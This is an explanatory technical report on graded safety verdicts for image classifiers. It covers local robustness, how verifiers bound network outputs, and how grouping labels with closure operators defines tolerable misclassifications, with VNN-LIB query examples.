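# Graded safety verdicts for image classifiers: grouping labels to define acceptable misclassifications

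## What does a safe-or-unsafe verdict say about an image classifier, and what does it leave out?

A graded safety verdict is a proven statement about how serious an image classifier's errors can become when its input changes slightly. Neural network verification normally gives one of two verdicts. The classifier is safe at a given image if no permitted change to that image alters its answer, and unsafe otherwise. An unsafe verdict doesn't distinguish a harmless error from one that causes a crash. Graded verdicts are an attempt to make that distinction while still proving the result.

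An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or 43 kinds of German road sign. Most classifiers today are neural networks. The network uses the picture's pixel values to compute a score (also called a logit) for each label, and predicts the label with the highest score. These networks can be accurate on ordinary pictures but easily mislabel slightly altered ones. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) includes photographs of cars that still looked like cars after small changes, but that a highly trained network labelled bird, frog, airplane and horse.

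### Scores, margins and local robustness

Whether the predicted label for a picture can change depends on which alterations one allows. The perturbation set contains every altered version of the picture that a query covers. It usually consists of all images whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most epsilon. Even a tiny epsilon allows too many images to test them all. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each may move by up to two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, there are up to 5^3072 altered images, a number with more than 2,100 digits. A classifier is locally robust at a picture if it predicts the same label for every image in the perturbation set. An image in the set that receives a different label is a counterexample.

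Suppose a classifier with three labels scores a photograph of a leopard 5.0 for leopard, 3.8 for jaguar and 0.4 for bus. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others, here 5.0 − 3.8 = 1.2. A positive margin means a correct prediction. If someone brightens a few pixels and the scores become 4.1, 4.4 and 0.6, the margin drops to 4.1 − 4.4 = −0.3. The prediction is then jaguar, and the altered photograph is a counterexample.

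Local robustness concerns the worst such case. In the form that Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) use in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, a classifier f is robust at an image x with true label y if

min over x′ in B(x) of min over i ≠ y of [ f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) ] > 0,

where B(x) is the perturbation set and f_i is the score of label i. The inner minimum picks the most threatening rival label, and the outer one picks the most threatening image. Some papers compare the altered images with the network's own prediction for the original picture instead of with the true label. The two versions agree whenever that prediction is correct.

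### How a verifier reaches its verdict

A verifier is a program designed to settle the question for the whole perturbation set at once. Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take impractically long on some networks. Most verifiers therefore begin by computing an over-approximation, a set of outputs that contains everything the network can produce on the perturbation set and possibly some outputs it cannot. If every output in this larger set satisfies the property, the network does too. If some outputs violate it, they may be ones the network cannot produce. For example, suppose the bounds place the leopard score between 3.5 and 5.4 and the jaguar score between 2.9 and 4.4. The ranges overlap, but there may be no single image on which the leopard score falls to 3.5 while the jaguar score rises to 4.4.

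The standard remedy is branch and bound, which Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. The verifier first runs the network on the input that its bounds suggest might violate the property. If the input does violate it, the search ends. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem, typically by choosing a neuron whose response has a kink at zero and treating negative and positive inputs to that neuron as separate cases. Each case allows tighter bounds. In their worked example, a small network with two inputs, the first bound misses the requirement by 2.1, but this is a false alarm. Both halves of the problem also raise false alarms, so they are split again. Of the four quarters, two pass, one raises another false alarm, and one contains a real counterexample, which ends the search.

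*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever the property holds. Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, since a program that always returned "true" would be complete and one that never did would be sound. Real verifiers can also return "unknown". An incomplete verifier does this when its bounds are too loose to decide. A complete verifier would eventually decide, but it returns "unknown" if it reaches the user's time limit first.

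*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how often verifiers reach no verdict in the field's annual competition. The rules give 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for an unknown or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer, so one wrong answer cancels the points from fifteen correct ones. On 200 queries about CIFAR-100, a dataset of small color photographs with 100 labels, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved robustness for 127, found counterexamples for 33, and left 40 open after 100 seconds each. The benchmark's proposers had already removed the easiest cases. Some queries stay open even with more time. In a separate run of 60,000 queries on six networks trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN had no answer to 2,994 after 1,000 seconds, and for one network it left 14.33% of queries unanswered.

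An "unsafe" verdict is easier to check than a "safe" one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, as the competition's organizers do. A proof of robustness depends on the verifier being free of bugs, and eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample (α,β-CROWN did so once, and an unfinished newcomer did so 955 times). Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs for "safe" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

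Verifiers also mostly treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas the deployed program rounds after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the resulting discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs. The paper tries to address this by running eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, but on average they gave only 11% correct verdicts and 3% incorrect ones. For now, then, "safe" means that the label cannot change within the set of images checked, for an idealized version of the network.

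### Three things the two values hide

Even a flawless verifier would not report which wrong label scored highest, because the definition discards that information. The inner minimum in the formula above runs over all wrong labels and keeps only the smallest difference. If another altered version of the leopard photograph scores 3.9 for leopard, 1.0 for jaguar and 4.2 for bus, the margin is 3.9 − 4.2 = −0.3. This is the same margin as when jaguar won, so mistaking the leopard for a bus gets the same verdict as mistaking it for a jaguar.

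In the competition's robustness queries, any image for which another class scores highest counts as a violation. One benchmark has 45 such queries on German road signs, at five sizes of perturbation. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and no tool proved any of them robust. These results show that the predicted sign can change, but not what it changes to. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) also use road signs to make this complaint in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*. A robot that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign can still slow down, because it has recognized a sign that demands caution, whereas one that mistakes it for a 50 mph limit has no such warning. The usual verdict is "not robust" in both cases.

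The verdict is also coarse because the labels may be finer than the task needs. They come from whoever assembled the dataset, often before the application existed. If a robot's controller halts at stop signs and yield signs alike, confusing the two doesn't change what the robot does, but a verifier that counts any other label as a violation will still report one. Practitioners already merge labels in some cases. One text benchmark in the same competition collapsed the classes of two datasets, one of them about medical queries, into "positive" and "negative" to simplify verification. Counting every other label as a violation is a convention, not a requirement of the competition's file format, which accepts many kinds of condition on the outputs.

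Finally, local robustness makes sense as a safety property only if every picture in the perturbation set should have the same label as the original. Huang and colleagues explicitly assumed that a human observer would find all points in the region close enough to belong to one class. This seems harmless for a small epsilon and a clear photograph, but it may be false for a sloppily written 4 that already resembles a 9. A counterexample may then reflect an ambiguous image rather than a fault in the network.

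### How many counterexamples would a person excuse?

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, a paper for an October 2025 workshop in Bologna, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues set out to measure how common such cases are. They ran α,β-CROWN on three networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), each at two values of epsilon, and on three networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs with ten labels. They drew 1,000 random images from each dataset.

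They test a counterexample against an "oracle", a stand-in for a domain expert who may give an image more than one label. If the oracle's labels for the altered image include the network's label, the error is visually justifiable and they count the counterexample as a false positive. Otherwise they count it as a true positive, a real fault. In one of their examples, the network reads an altered 0 as a 6. The altered digit does resemble a 6, so the oracle would accept either label. In another, the network reads an altered 1 as a 3, though any person would still see a 1.

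Since nobody can inspect thousands of images, a vote among other neural networks replaced the expert. A label was accepted if at least three of nine classifiers chose it for digits, or at least four of thirteen for photographs. The headline rates of justifiable counterexamples under this test are 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs, but these match only the first network in each table (48 of 695 and 12 of 615). The rates are 5.7% (190 of 3,320) over all six digit settings and 3.4% (75 of 2,231) over the three photograph networks.

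The vote did poorly when checked by eye in those first two settings. Among the digits, 13 of the 48 errors it classed as justifiable were real faults, and 44 of the 647 it classed as real faults were justifiable. Correcting for both leaves 79 justifiable counterexamples out of 695, or 11.4%. (The paper prints 12.86%, but its figure of 88.63% for real faults implies 11.4%.) The same correction for photographs gives 35 of 615, or 5.7%. An ensemble of similar networks is a doubtful substitute for human judgment, because an alteration that fools one network often fools others, and the vote may then class an error as justifiable when no person would. The paper does not report how many people judged the images or how often they agreed.

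In a final experiment, Afzal and colleagues changed the query so that the verifier searched for an altered image whose label lay outside the set the ensemble had given the original image. The table shows their counts for the two-layer digit network at the smaller epsilon.

| Query and judge | Counterexamples | Justifiable | Share | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard query, judged by ensemble | 695 | 48 | 6.9% | 294 |
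| Standard query, judged by people | 695 | 79 | 11.4% | 294 |
| Ensemble-guided query, judged by people | 682 | 22 | 3.2% | 307 |

The share of excusable counterexamples fell sharply, and the paper concludes that ordinary local robustness is too conservative, so that verifiers withhold approval from networks an expert would trust. The last column supports this only weakly, since only 13 more of the 993 images gained a proof of robustness. Most of the other excusable counterexamples seem to have been replaced by inexcusable ones, as the number of real faults rose from 616 to 660. A perturbation set that contains an ambiguous counterexample often seems to contain a plainly wrong one too, and the verifier had simply found the ambiguous one first. Another 22 excusable counterexamples remained, probably because the guided query excludes labels that fit the original image, while the test for a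 justifiable error uses the altered image. An alteration can push a digit toward a label that did not fit before.

Ambiguity therefore accounts for a modest part of the problem, at least for digits and small photographs. On the deepest digit network at the larger epsilon, the ensemble classed 14 counterexamples as acceptable, while 231 of 840 queries timed out.

### Distance, frequency and severity

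Verification can give more than two values in several ways, which measure different things. One is to measure how far the input must move before the label changes. The road-sign benchmark does this crudely by repeating the same check at five values of epsilon. Huang and colleagues mention a statistical version from earlier work, the average minimum distance to a misclassification.

Another approach is to measure what share of inputs fails. The older notion of risk does this by taking the probability of a misclassification, weighted by how often each image occurs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and that a verifier also proves robust. One of the networks in the 2026 competition labels 83.54% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% for changes of up to two brightness steps. Since 6.58% of the queries timed out,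 the true share of robust images may be somewhat higher. One can also take a single perturbation set and estimate what fraction of the altered versions of one picture are misclassified.

Neither epsilon nor certified accuracy depends on which wrong label appears. Two road-sign classifiers could have the same values for both, even if one fails only by confusing stop with yield and the other only by reading stop as a speed limit. Telling them apart requires grading how bad the wrong label is, which is the subject of this report. Marzari and colleagues base their grades on groups of labels that can tolerably be confused with each other. Both directions of a confusion count the same within a group, so if taking a stop sign for a yield sign is worse than the reverse, the grade needs a separate severity rating for each direction.

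## How does merging labels define which misclassifications are acceptable?

The simplest way to define tolerable errors is to sort the labels into groups and accept any confusion within a group. For example, an analyst might sort a classifier's six labels into critical signs (stop and yield), speed limits (30 mph and 50 mph) and information signs (parking and hospital). This is a partition, because each label falls into exactly one group. Suppose the classifier can label altered versions of a stop sign photograph only as stop or yield. It is not locally robust at this photograph, because its label can change. But it is abstract safe, which means that the label can change, but only within one accepted group. If 50 mph were also possible, no group would contain all three labels, and the verdict would be unsafe.

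Marzari and colleagues use the same critical group to show how merging labels can settle a case that the exact labels leave undecided. In their example, a verifier bounds the stop score between 1 and 3 and the yield score between 2 and 4. Because the ranges overlap, the bounds don't determine which of the two signs will score higher. But the predicted sign is still certain to be critical as long as no other sign can outscore both, because stop and yield are both in the critical group.

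### From a partition to a closure operator

Partitions are too restrictive for some purposes, since a label may reasonably belong in two groups. A more general definition comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of analyzing programs by computing with coarse descriptions of data instead of exact values. In *Adversities in Abstract Interpretation*, Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni (2024) applied it to classifiers by modeling the error an analyst will tolerate as an abstraction of the labels.

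Write L for the set of all labels. The analyst lists the accepted groups, each of which is a set of labels, under two conditions. L itself is on the list, and whenever two groups are on the list, so is the set of labels they share. For the six road signs, the list is

∅, {stop, yield}, {30 mph, 50 mph}, {parking, hospital}, L.

The empty set ∅ appears only because separate groups share no labels.

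With these conditions, every set S of labels has a smallest accepted group that contains it, written cl(S). This group consists of the labels common to all accepted groups that contain S (L is always one of them). For example, cl({stop}) and cl({stop, yield}) are both {stop, yield}, while cl({stop, 50 mph}) is L.

The rule cl is a closure operator, which *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) defines by three properties: cl(S) always contains S, adding labels to S never removes any from cl(S), and applying cl a second time changes nothing. The sets that cl leaves unchanged are exactly the accepted groups, so the operator and the list of groups each determine the other.

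Reaching L counts as unsafe, because knowing that the answer will be one of the labels rules nothing out. The same three authors, Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni, take a similar view of program analysis in *How fitting is your abstract domain?*. They point out that an abstraction returning "anything could happen" for every query passes the field's usual test of precision. The test only checks whether computing with coarse data loses more information than the coarse data had already lost, and in this case it had already lost everything. They call an abstraction adequate only if its result stays strictly below a chosen bound. The loosest possible bound is "anything could happen", so an abstraction that always returns that result is never adequate.

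The verdicts depend on which groups are on the list. Campion and colleagues also build a closure operator from a partition, but differently. They divide the integers into negative numbers, zero and positive numbers, and map each set of integers to the union of all the blocks that contain any of its members, so {−1, 1} becomes "all nonzero integers". For road signs, this method would put every union of groups on the list, including the union of critical signs and speed limits. The set {stop, 50 mph} would map to that union, which is smaller than L. Reading a stop sign as a 50 mph limit would therefore count as acceptable just because the network could not also output parking or hospital. A list meant for safety verdicts should include a union only if the analyst accepts every confusion between labels in it.

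### Three definitions

Let h(x) be the label that the network predicts for an image x, let B(x) be the perturbation set around x, and let R(x) be the set of all labels that the network predicts somewhere in B(x). Giacobazzi and colleagues proposed two weakened forms of robustness in 2024, and later papers by overlapping teams restate both. An image x has **abstract robustness** if every altered version has the same smallest group as the original:

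cl({h(x′)}) = cl({h(x)}) for every x′ in B(x).

It has **coherence** if some accepted group other than L contains every label the network can give:

cl(R(x)) ⊊ L.

The symbol ⊊ means "contained in but not equal to". A classifier has either property if the condition holds for every image in a chosen set. Giacobazzi and colleagues allow qualitative perturbation sets as well as balls of radius epsilon. A qualitative set contains every input that shares some property with the original. They also use the definitions to find how small the perturbation must be, or how coarse the groups, for a given classifier to count as adequately robust.

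Marzari and colleagues replaced both the single image and the exact network with approximations. They start from a region X, given as a range of values for each pixel, and a perturbation widens it to a larger region X̄. The verifier computes a range for each label's score over the whole of X̄ and keeps every label that these ranges don't rule out. Call the set of remaining labels R♯(X̄). It is an over-approximation of the labels that the network really predicts in the region. The classifier has **abstract coherence** on X if

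cl(R♯(X̄)) ⊊ L.

(The original formulas carry each label's score or range along with it, which makes no difference when the groups depend only on labels.)

Abstract robustness compares each altered image with the original, whereas coherence and abstract coherence consider all the possible labels together. Coherence depends only on the network, the images and the groups. Abstract coherence also depends on the verifier's bounds, so the same classifier may fail with loose bounds and pass with tighter ones. Ordinary verification is the special case in which the only group in the list besides L is the set of outputs that the analyst considers safe.

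In Definition 5 of their paper, which states the verification problem, Marzari and colleagues call a network abstract safe if cl(R♯(X̄)) ⊆ L. As printed, this condition holds for every network, since any set of labels is contained in L. They clearly mean strict containment, because their definition of abstract coherence uses the strict sign and the worked example after Definition 5 requires the result to differ from L.

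### Why abstract coherence implies coherence but not the reverse

The main theorem of the 2025 paper is that abstract coherence on a region guarantees coherence at every image in it. The proof combines three facts. The perturbation set of each image x in X lies inside the widened region X̄. Every label that the network predicts on X̄ belongs to R♯(X̄), because the bounds over-approximate the network. And adding labels to a set never makes its closure smaller. Therefore

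cl(R(x)) ⊆ cl(R♯(X̄)) ⊊ L.

This is useful because nobody can run the network on every image in B(x), whereas a verifier can compute R♯(X̄).

The reverse isn't always true, because bounds can produce false alarms. Suppose stop always scores higher than every other sign, but the computed ranges for stop and 50 mph overlap. Coherence holds, but abstract coherence fails because the verifier can't exclude 50 mph.

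Marzari and colleagues illustrate the failure with a toy network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and three labels. The analyst accepts confusion between labels 1 and 2 but considers label 3 unsafe. They check coherence around (0.5, 0.5), but only for altered inputs whose two values are equal. Label 1 always wins on those inputs. For abstract coherence, they let the two values vary independently. The bounds can then no longer rule out label 3, and label 3 does beat label 1 at (0.2808, 0.0508), by 0.4368 to 0.4287.

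They conclude that coherence can hide unsafe behavior that abstract coherence reveals. The example doesn't support this, because the two checks covered different inputs. The offending point lies within 0.5 of the center in both coordinates, so a coherence check over the full square would also have failed. For the same set of images, abstract coherence is best understood as a test for coherence that a computer can carry out. Passing it proves coherence, but failing it is inconclusive unless someone finds a real counterexample.

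### When a label belongs to two groups

When the list partitions the labels into at least two groups and includes no unions of them, abstract robustness and coherence are equivalent. If every altered image has the same smallest group as the original, then that group contains all of R(x), and coherence holds. Conversely, if one group contains all of R(x), it is the smallest group around each of those labels. Those labels include the original prediction, since an image belongs to its own perturbation set, so abstract robustness holds. The equivalence fails if all the labels are in one group. Every classifier then has abstract robustness, since every label has the same smallest group, but none has coherence, since that group is L.

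The two properties also differ when groups overlap, as they do in the hierarchy that Marzari and colleagues built for CIFAR-10. Its first level keeps all ten labels separate. The second has four categories, called mammiferous, non-mammiferous, terrain vehicles and other vehicles. Going by these names, the mammals are cat, deer, dog and horse, the other animals are bird and frog, the terrain vehicles are car and truck, and the other vehicles are airplane and ship. But horse is also classed as a terrain vehicle, presumably because people ride horses. Since mammals and terrain vehicles share horse, {horse} must also be on the list. Without it, horse would be in two groups, neither containing the other, and cl({horse}) would be undefined. The third level has only animals and vehicles, and {horse} is on that list for the same reason.

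A network may label some altered versions of a cat photograph as cat and others as horse. Both are mammals, so coherence holds at the second level. Abstract robustness fails because the smallest group containing cat is the mammals, while the smallest group containing horse is {horse}. The group {horse} is on the list only to make the closure operator work, but it turns a tolerated confusion into a violation. Marzari and colleagues say that their second level allows any misclassification within a category, which matches coherence.

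If a label belongs to no accepted group except L, a network that always answers with that label has abstract robustness, because its answer never changes, but it lacks coherence. Every label must therefore belong to at least one accepted group smaller than L, even if it is the only label in that group.

Because the groups overlap, confusing cat with horse is acceptable at the second level, and so is confusing horse with car, but confusing cat with car is not. In a partition, accepting the first two confusions would mean accepting the third.

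### Ordering the levels

The table shows the smallest accepted group at each level of the CIFAR-10 hierarchy for six sets of labels that a network might give to the altered versions of one picture.

| Possible labels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Finest level that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | {cat} | mammals | animals | 1 |
| cat, dog | L | mammals | animals | 2 |
| cat, frog | L | L | animals | 3 |
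| horse, car | L | terrain vehicles | vehicles | 2 |
| horse, airplane | L | L | vehicles | 3 |
| cat, horse, car | L | L | L | none (unsafe) |

The last column gives the graded verdict, which is the smallest i for which clᵢ(R(x)) ⊊ L, where cl₁, cl₂ and cl₃ are the closure operators of the three levels. If there is no such i, the verdict is "unsafe". Level 1 is the usual "safe", since it allows only one label. The overlap has an odd consequence in the fifth row, where a network that can classify a horse as an airplane passes at level 3 because horse counts as a vehicle.

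This scale works only if passing one level guarantees passing all the coarser ones. That holds if every group at one level, apart from L, lies inside some group other than L at the next coarser level. A set of labels that fits inside the smaller group then also fits inside the larger one. In the CIFAR-10 hierarchy, {cat} lies inside mammals, and mammals lies inside animals. Suppose instead that an analyst groups road signs by urgency at one level and by shape at the next. A network that confuses stop with yield could pass the first level and fail the second, because stop signs are octagonal and yield signs are triangular.

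The verdict depends on whether the groups fit inside one another, and neither of the published results about comparing abstractions quite captures this condition. Marzari and colleagues prove that a network that is safe for a set S of outputs is abstract safe for any list of groups that includes S. Their second CIFAR-10 level doesn't include {cat}, so the result doesn't extend a proof for {cat} from the first level to the second. The same argument still works, because {cat} is contained in the mammals. Campion and colleagues call one closure operator more precise than another if its result is always contained in the other's. The first two CIFAR-10 levels aren't comparable by that standard, because the first sends {cat} to a smaller set than the second does but sends {cat, dog} to a larger one (L rather than the mammals).

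An analyst can also list the groups for all levels together, so that applying cl once returns the grade. Marzari and colleagues do this for a toy network with three inputs and five outputs, of which outputs 2, 3 and 5 are safe, output 1 is tolerable and output 4 is unacceptable. The accepted groups are {2, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and the full set. For the original region of inputs, only outputs 2 and 5 are possible, so the network is safe. When they widened the range of the first or the third input by 0.8, output 1 also became possible, and the verdict dropped to abstract safe. The same change to the second input left the network safe. A search of the region widened in the third input confirmed that the network selects output 1 in a small part of it. The grades show which inputs affect safety more, at least when each varies alone.

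### A stable answer may still be wrong

None of the three definitions uses the true label, so they establish that a network's answer is stable, not that the answer is correct. Suppose a network reads a photographed stop sign as 50 mph, so that a car relying on it would drive past the sign, and the permitted changes only move its answer between 50 mph and 30 mph. Both are speed limits, so the photograph has abstract robustness and coherence, and with tight enough bounds it has abstract coherence too. If the network always answered 50 mph, it would pass even at the level of exact labels.

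To rule out such cases, the analyst must require that the accepted group contain the true label y. A simple way is to add y to the set of possible labels before taking the closure:

cl(R(x) ∪ {y}) ⊊ L.

For the misread sign, this set is {stop, 30 mph, 50 mph} and its closure is L, so the verdict is correctly unsafe. If the network labels the original picture correctly, y is already in R(x) and the extra condition changes nothing. The stronger requirement therefore needs a separate check only if an experiment includes misclassified pictures.

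A stricter version requires every possible answer to lie in cl({y}), the smallest group around the true label. The two versions agree when the groups form a partition, but when groups overlap, the stricter version can allow a confusion in one direction and not the other. At the second CIFAR-10 level, the network may classify a cat as a horse, because horse is in the smallest group around cat, but it may classify a horse only as a horse. This asymmetry comes from the overlap, not from a judgment about which mistake is worse. The toy network with five outputs avoids the problem in another way. Every group on its list contains all the safe outputs, so the group in the verdict is always built around the intended answers.

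### Abstract robustness and Lipschitz continuity

All these definitions fix the perturbation in advance and allow no change of group within it. In October 2026, Campion and colleagues related abstract robustness to Lipschitz continuity, a standard mathematical property that limits how fast a function's output can change. A function is Lipschitz continuous if the distance between two outputs is at most k times the distance between the inputs, for some constant k. In abstract Lipschitz continuity, the distances are between properties of the data. Given a closure operator η for inputs, a closure operator ρ for outputs, and a distance d on each side, it requires

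d(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(x′))) ≤ k · d(η(x), η(x′)) for all inputs x and x′.

One of their examples is a crude malware detector that counts how often a suspicious pattern occurs in a file. The input property ignores the order of the bytes, and the output property gives the count only as a band of ten, such as 0–9 or 10–19. Adding one occurrence can raise the count from 9 to 10, which moves the top of the band from 9 to 19. The smallest constant for which the detector satisfies the condition is therefore k = 10.

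Abstract robustness is related to the k = 0 case of the Lipschitz condition, in which no finite change to the input may alter the output's group. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* proves that this case implies abstract robustness at every radius epsilon, provided that η is the identity (so that inputs are compared directly) and that only identical groups have distance zero. In an earlier draft, Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues wrote that the k = 0 case "collapses" to abstract robustness, which the October version corrects. For one fixed radius, the Lipschitz condition with k = 0 is generally stronger, because abstract robustness places no direct constraint on inputs more than epsilon apart. The two are equivalent only if abstract robustness holds at every radius. The paper's counterexample is a small program on sets of integers, observed only through the signs of its outputs. It has abstract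 robustness at every radius below 1 but at no radius of 1 or more, so it fails the Lipschitz condition with k = 0, although it satisfies the condition with k = 1.

The 2026 comparison uses a global form of abstract robustness, in which every possible input counts as an input of interest. This is far too strong for an image classifier because a series of small changes can turn any picture into any other. A classifier that met this definition would have to put every picture in the same group, even if the radius were a single brightness step. The 2024 definition avoids this problem by covering only the chosen images of interest, as local robustness does.

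Allowing a positive k doesn't help much either. Among all possible pictures, some pair that differs by one brightness step falls into different groups. With an ordinary distance between groups, the smallest possible k is the largest distance between the groups of any two pictures that differ by one step, however stable the network is around the pictures that matter. A Lipschitz condition limited to part of the input space would suit classifiers better, and Campion and colleagues listed this local form as future work in the earlier draft.

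## How can a verifier prove that errors stay inside a group?

To prove that a network's errors stay inside a group, a verifier must rule out every label outside the group for every image in the perturbation set, but it doesn't need to determine which label inside the group scores highest. Marzari and colleagues rule out the outside labels with a short procedure based on the range of each label's score. The procedure is fast, but it can fail to prove the property for networks that have it, and the verifier must then divide the problem into smaller cases.

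### Finding the labels that could win

The procedure starts by computing a lower and an upper bound for each label's score. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which begins with a range for each input value and works forward through the network, one neuron at a time. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Its value is at least 2 × 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 × 1 − 0 = 2. If the neuron then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, its output lies between 0 and 2. The ranges at the last layer are the bounds on the scores.

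The verifier then discards every label whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound, since the label with that lower bound is certain to score higher. The remaining labels are the candidates, which form the set R♯(X̄) in the definition of abstract coherence. The verifier then finds the smallest accepted group that contains all the candidates. The network is abstract safe if this group is smaller than the full list of labels.

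The table shows the score ranges for the five-output toy network, whose accepted groups are {2, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and the full set. In the original region, the first two inputs range from 0 to 1 and the third from 0.8 to 1. Marzari and colleagues then let the third input also range from 0 to 1.

| Output | Original region | Third input widened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 7.4 | 0.8 to 7.4 |
| 2 | 7.8 to 14.7 | 3.5 to 15.5 |
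| 3 | 5.4 to 6.62 | 3.4 to 6.7 |
| 4 | −11 to −5.2 | −11 to −0.5 |
| 5 | 7.8 to 17.4 | 3.2 to 18.2 |
| Highest lower bound | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Candidates | 2, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |

In the original region, outputs 2 and 5 both score at least 7.8, which outputs 1, 3 and 4 can't reach. The bounds don't determine whether 2 or 5 wins, but both are in {2, 3, 5}, so the network is safe. After the widening, the highest guaranteed score is 3.5, and outputs 1 and 3 might exceed it. The verifier can discard only output 4, which never scores above −0.5. The four remaining candidates are all in {1, 2, 3, 5}, so the verdict is abstract safe after a single pass through the network.

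A worked case in the paper's appendix keeps the widened ranges but changes output 1's to run from −3.6 to 3.2. The verifier can now discard output 1 too, because 3.2 is below 3.5, and outputs 2, 3 and 5 remain. (The appendix has a misprint here. It concludes that "y2" cannot be chosen, but the comparison and the final set both show that this should be y1.)

The published algorithm discards a label even if its upper bound only equals another label's lower bound, which can be a mistake when the two labels tie. In the same example, output 1's upper bound and output 5's lower bound are both 3.2, so the algorithm would discard output 1 on that comparison alone. But the two outputs might tie at 3.2, and a classifier might then choose output 1. The error is harmless here because output 2 rules out output 1 anyway. In the worst case, if two labels both scored exactly 3 on every input and all the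 others scored less, the algorithm would discard every label, and an empty set of candidates counts as safe. Discarding a label only when its upper bound is strictly lower, as described above, avoids the problem.

### The group margin

The property can also be written as a condition on a single number. For a group G, the group margin at an altered image x′ is

m_G(x′) = max over i in G of f_i(x′) − max over j outside G of f_j(x′).

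If the group margin is positive for every x′ in B(x), every prediction lies in G. The two altered leopard photographs described earlier had the same ordinary margin of −0.3. The first scored 4.1 for leopard, 4.4 for jaguar and 0.6 for bus. If leopard and jaguar form a group, its group margin is 4.4 − 0.6 = 3.8. The second scored 3.9 for leopard, 1.0 for jaguar and 4.2 for bus, so its group margin is 3.9 − 4.2 = −0.3, and only this photograph violates the group property.

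A violation is therefore an image on which some label outside the group scores at least as high as every label inside it. This condition is a disjunction of conjunctions, or an "or" of "ands". Each outside label contributes one "and", which requires that label to match or beat each member of the group.

A group of g labels among K has K − g alternatives of g comparisons each, or g(K − g) comparisons in all. Ordinary robustness is the special case of a group with one member, so with ten labels it has nine alternatives of one comparison each. A group of four among ten labels has six alternatives and 24 comparisons. A group of five among the 100 labels of CIFAR-100 has 95 alternatives and 475 comparisons, compared with 99 of each for an exact label. The number of comparisons matters little because each one is tiny compared with the network.

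More importantly, a group property changes how a verifier can divide the problem. Under ordinary robustness, the correct label must beat each rival on every image, so the verifier can treat the rivals one at a time. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma et al., 2026) does this by defining a separate worst-case margin for each wrong label, and an image is robust if the correct label beats every wrong one. With a group property, the verifier can still treat the labels outside the group one at a time. But different group members may beat the same outside label on different images, so the verifier can't always pick one member and prove that it wins on every image.

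### Writing the query for existing tools

Most verifiers read their queries in VNN-LIB, the standard format of the annual competition. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the latest version, in which a query is satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true. The analyst must therefore describe the violation rather than the desired property, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticizes the format for making analysts write this negation by hand. An "unsatisfiable" result means that no violation exists and the property holds, while a "satisfiable" result comes with a counterexample.

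Suppose Y0 to Y5 are the scores for stop, yield, 30 mph, 50 mph, parking and hospital. In the older notation of version 1.0, the assertion for the critical group is

```
(assert (or
  (and (>= Y2 Y0) (>= Y2 Y1))
  (and (>= Y3 Y0) (>= Y3 Y1))
  (and (>= Y4 Y0) (>= Y4 Y1))
  (and (>= Y5 Y0) (>= Y5 Y1))))
```

The rest of the query gives the range of each pixel. Both versions of the format support these connectives and comparisons, and Ladner and colleagues describe the competition's queries as disjunctions over conjunctions. Marzari and colleagues are therefore right that existing tools can check such groups, and they used α,β-CROWN for their image experiments. If a tool accepts only a single conjunction, the usual solution is to run each alternative as a separate query, as *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes. The critical group takes four runs, and the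 property holds if all four return "unsatisfiable".

Because the comparisons use "greater than or equal to", an exact tie counts as a violation. A proof is therefore slightly stronger than necessary, since it must show that the highest score in the group is strictly above every score outside it. Rounding also makes near-ties a problem in practice. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample counted against another tool's proof only if, when the organizers ran the network on it, the outputs met the stated conditions exactly. If the outputs met them only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earned full points, but the counterexample couldn't overturn a proof.

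Overlapping groups may require more than one query. In the CIFAR-10 hierarchy, horse is both a mammal and a terrain vehicle. For a picture that the network labels horse, the verifier must test each group separately, and coherence holds if either group contains all the errors.

Verifiers have been tested on group properties of this kind almost from the start. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an early exact verifier and tested it on ten properties of the neural networks in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks have five possible outputs, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the output with the lowest score wins. One property required that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, which makes the other three outputs an accepted group. The verifier timed out on it. Another property required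 that, if the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left", the output be either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours and 116,697 case splits, the verifier found an input that violated this property. Simulations had already revealed the same fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 2026 competition still included all ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

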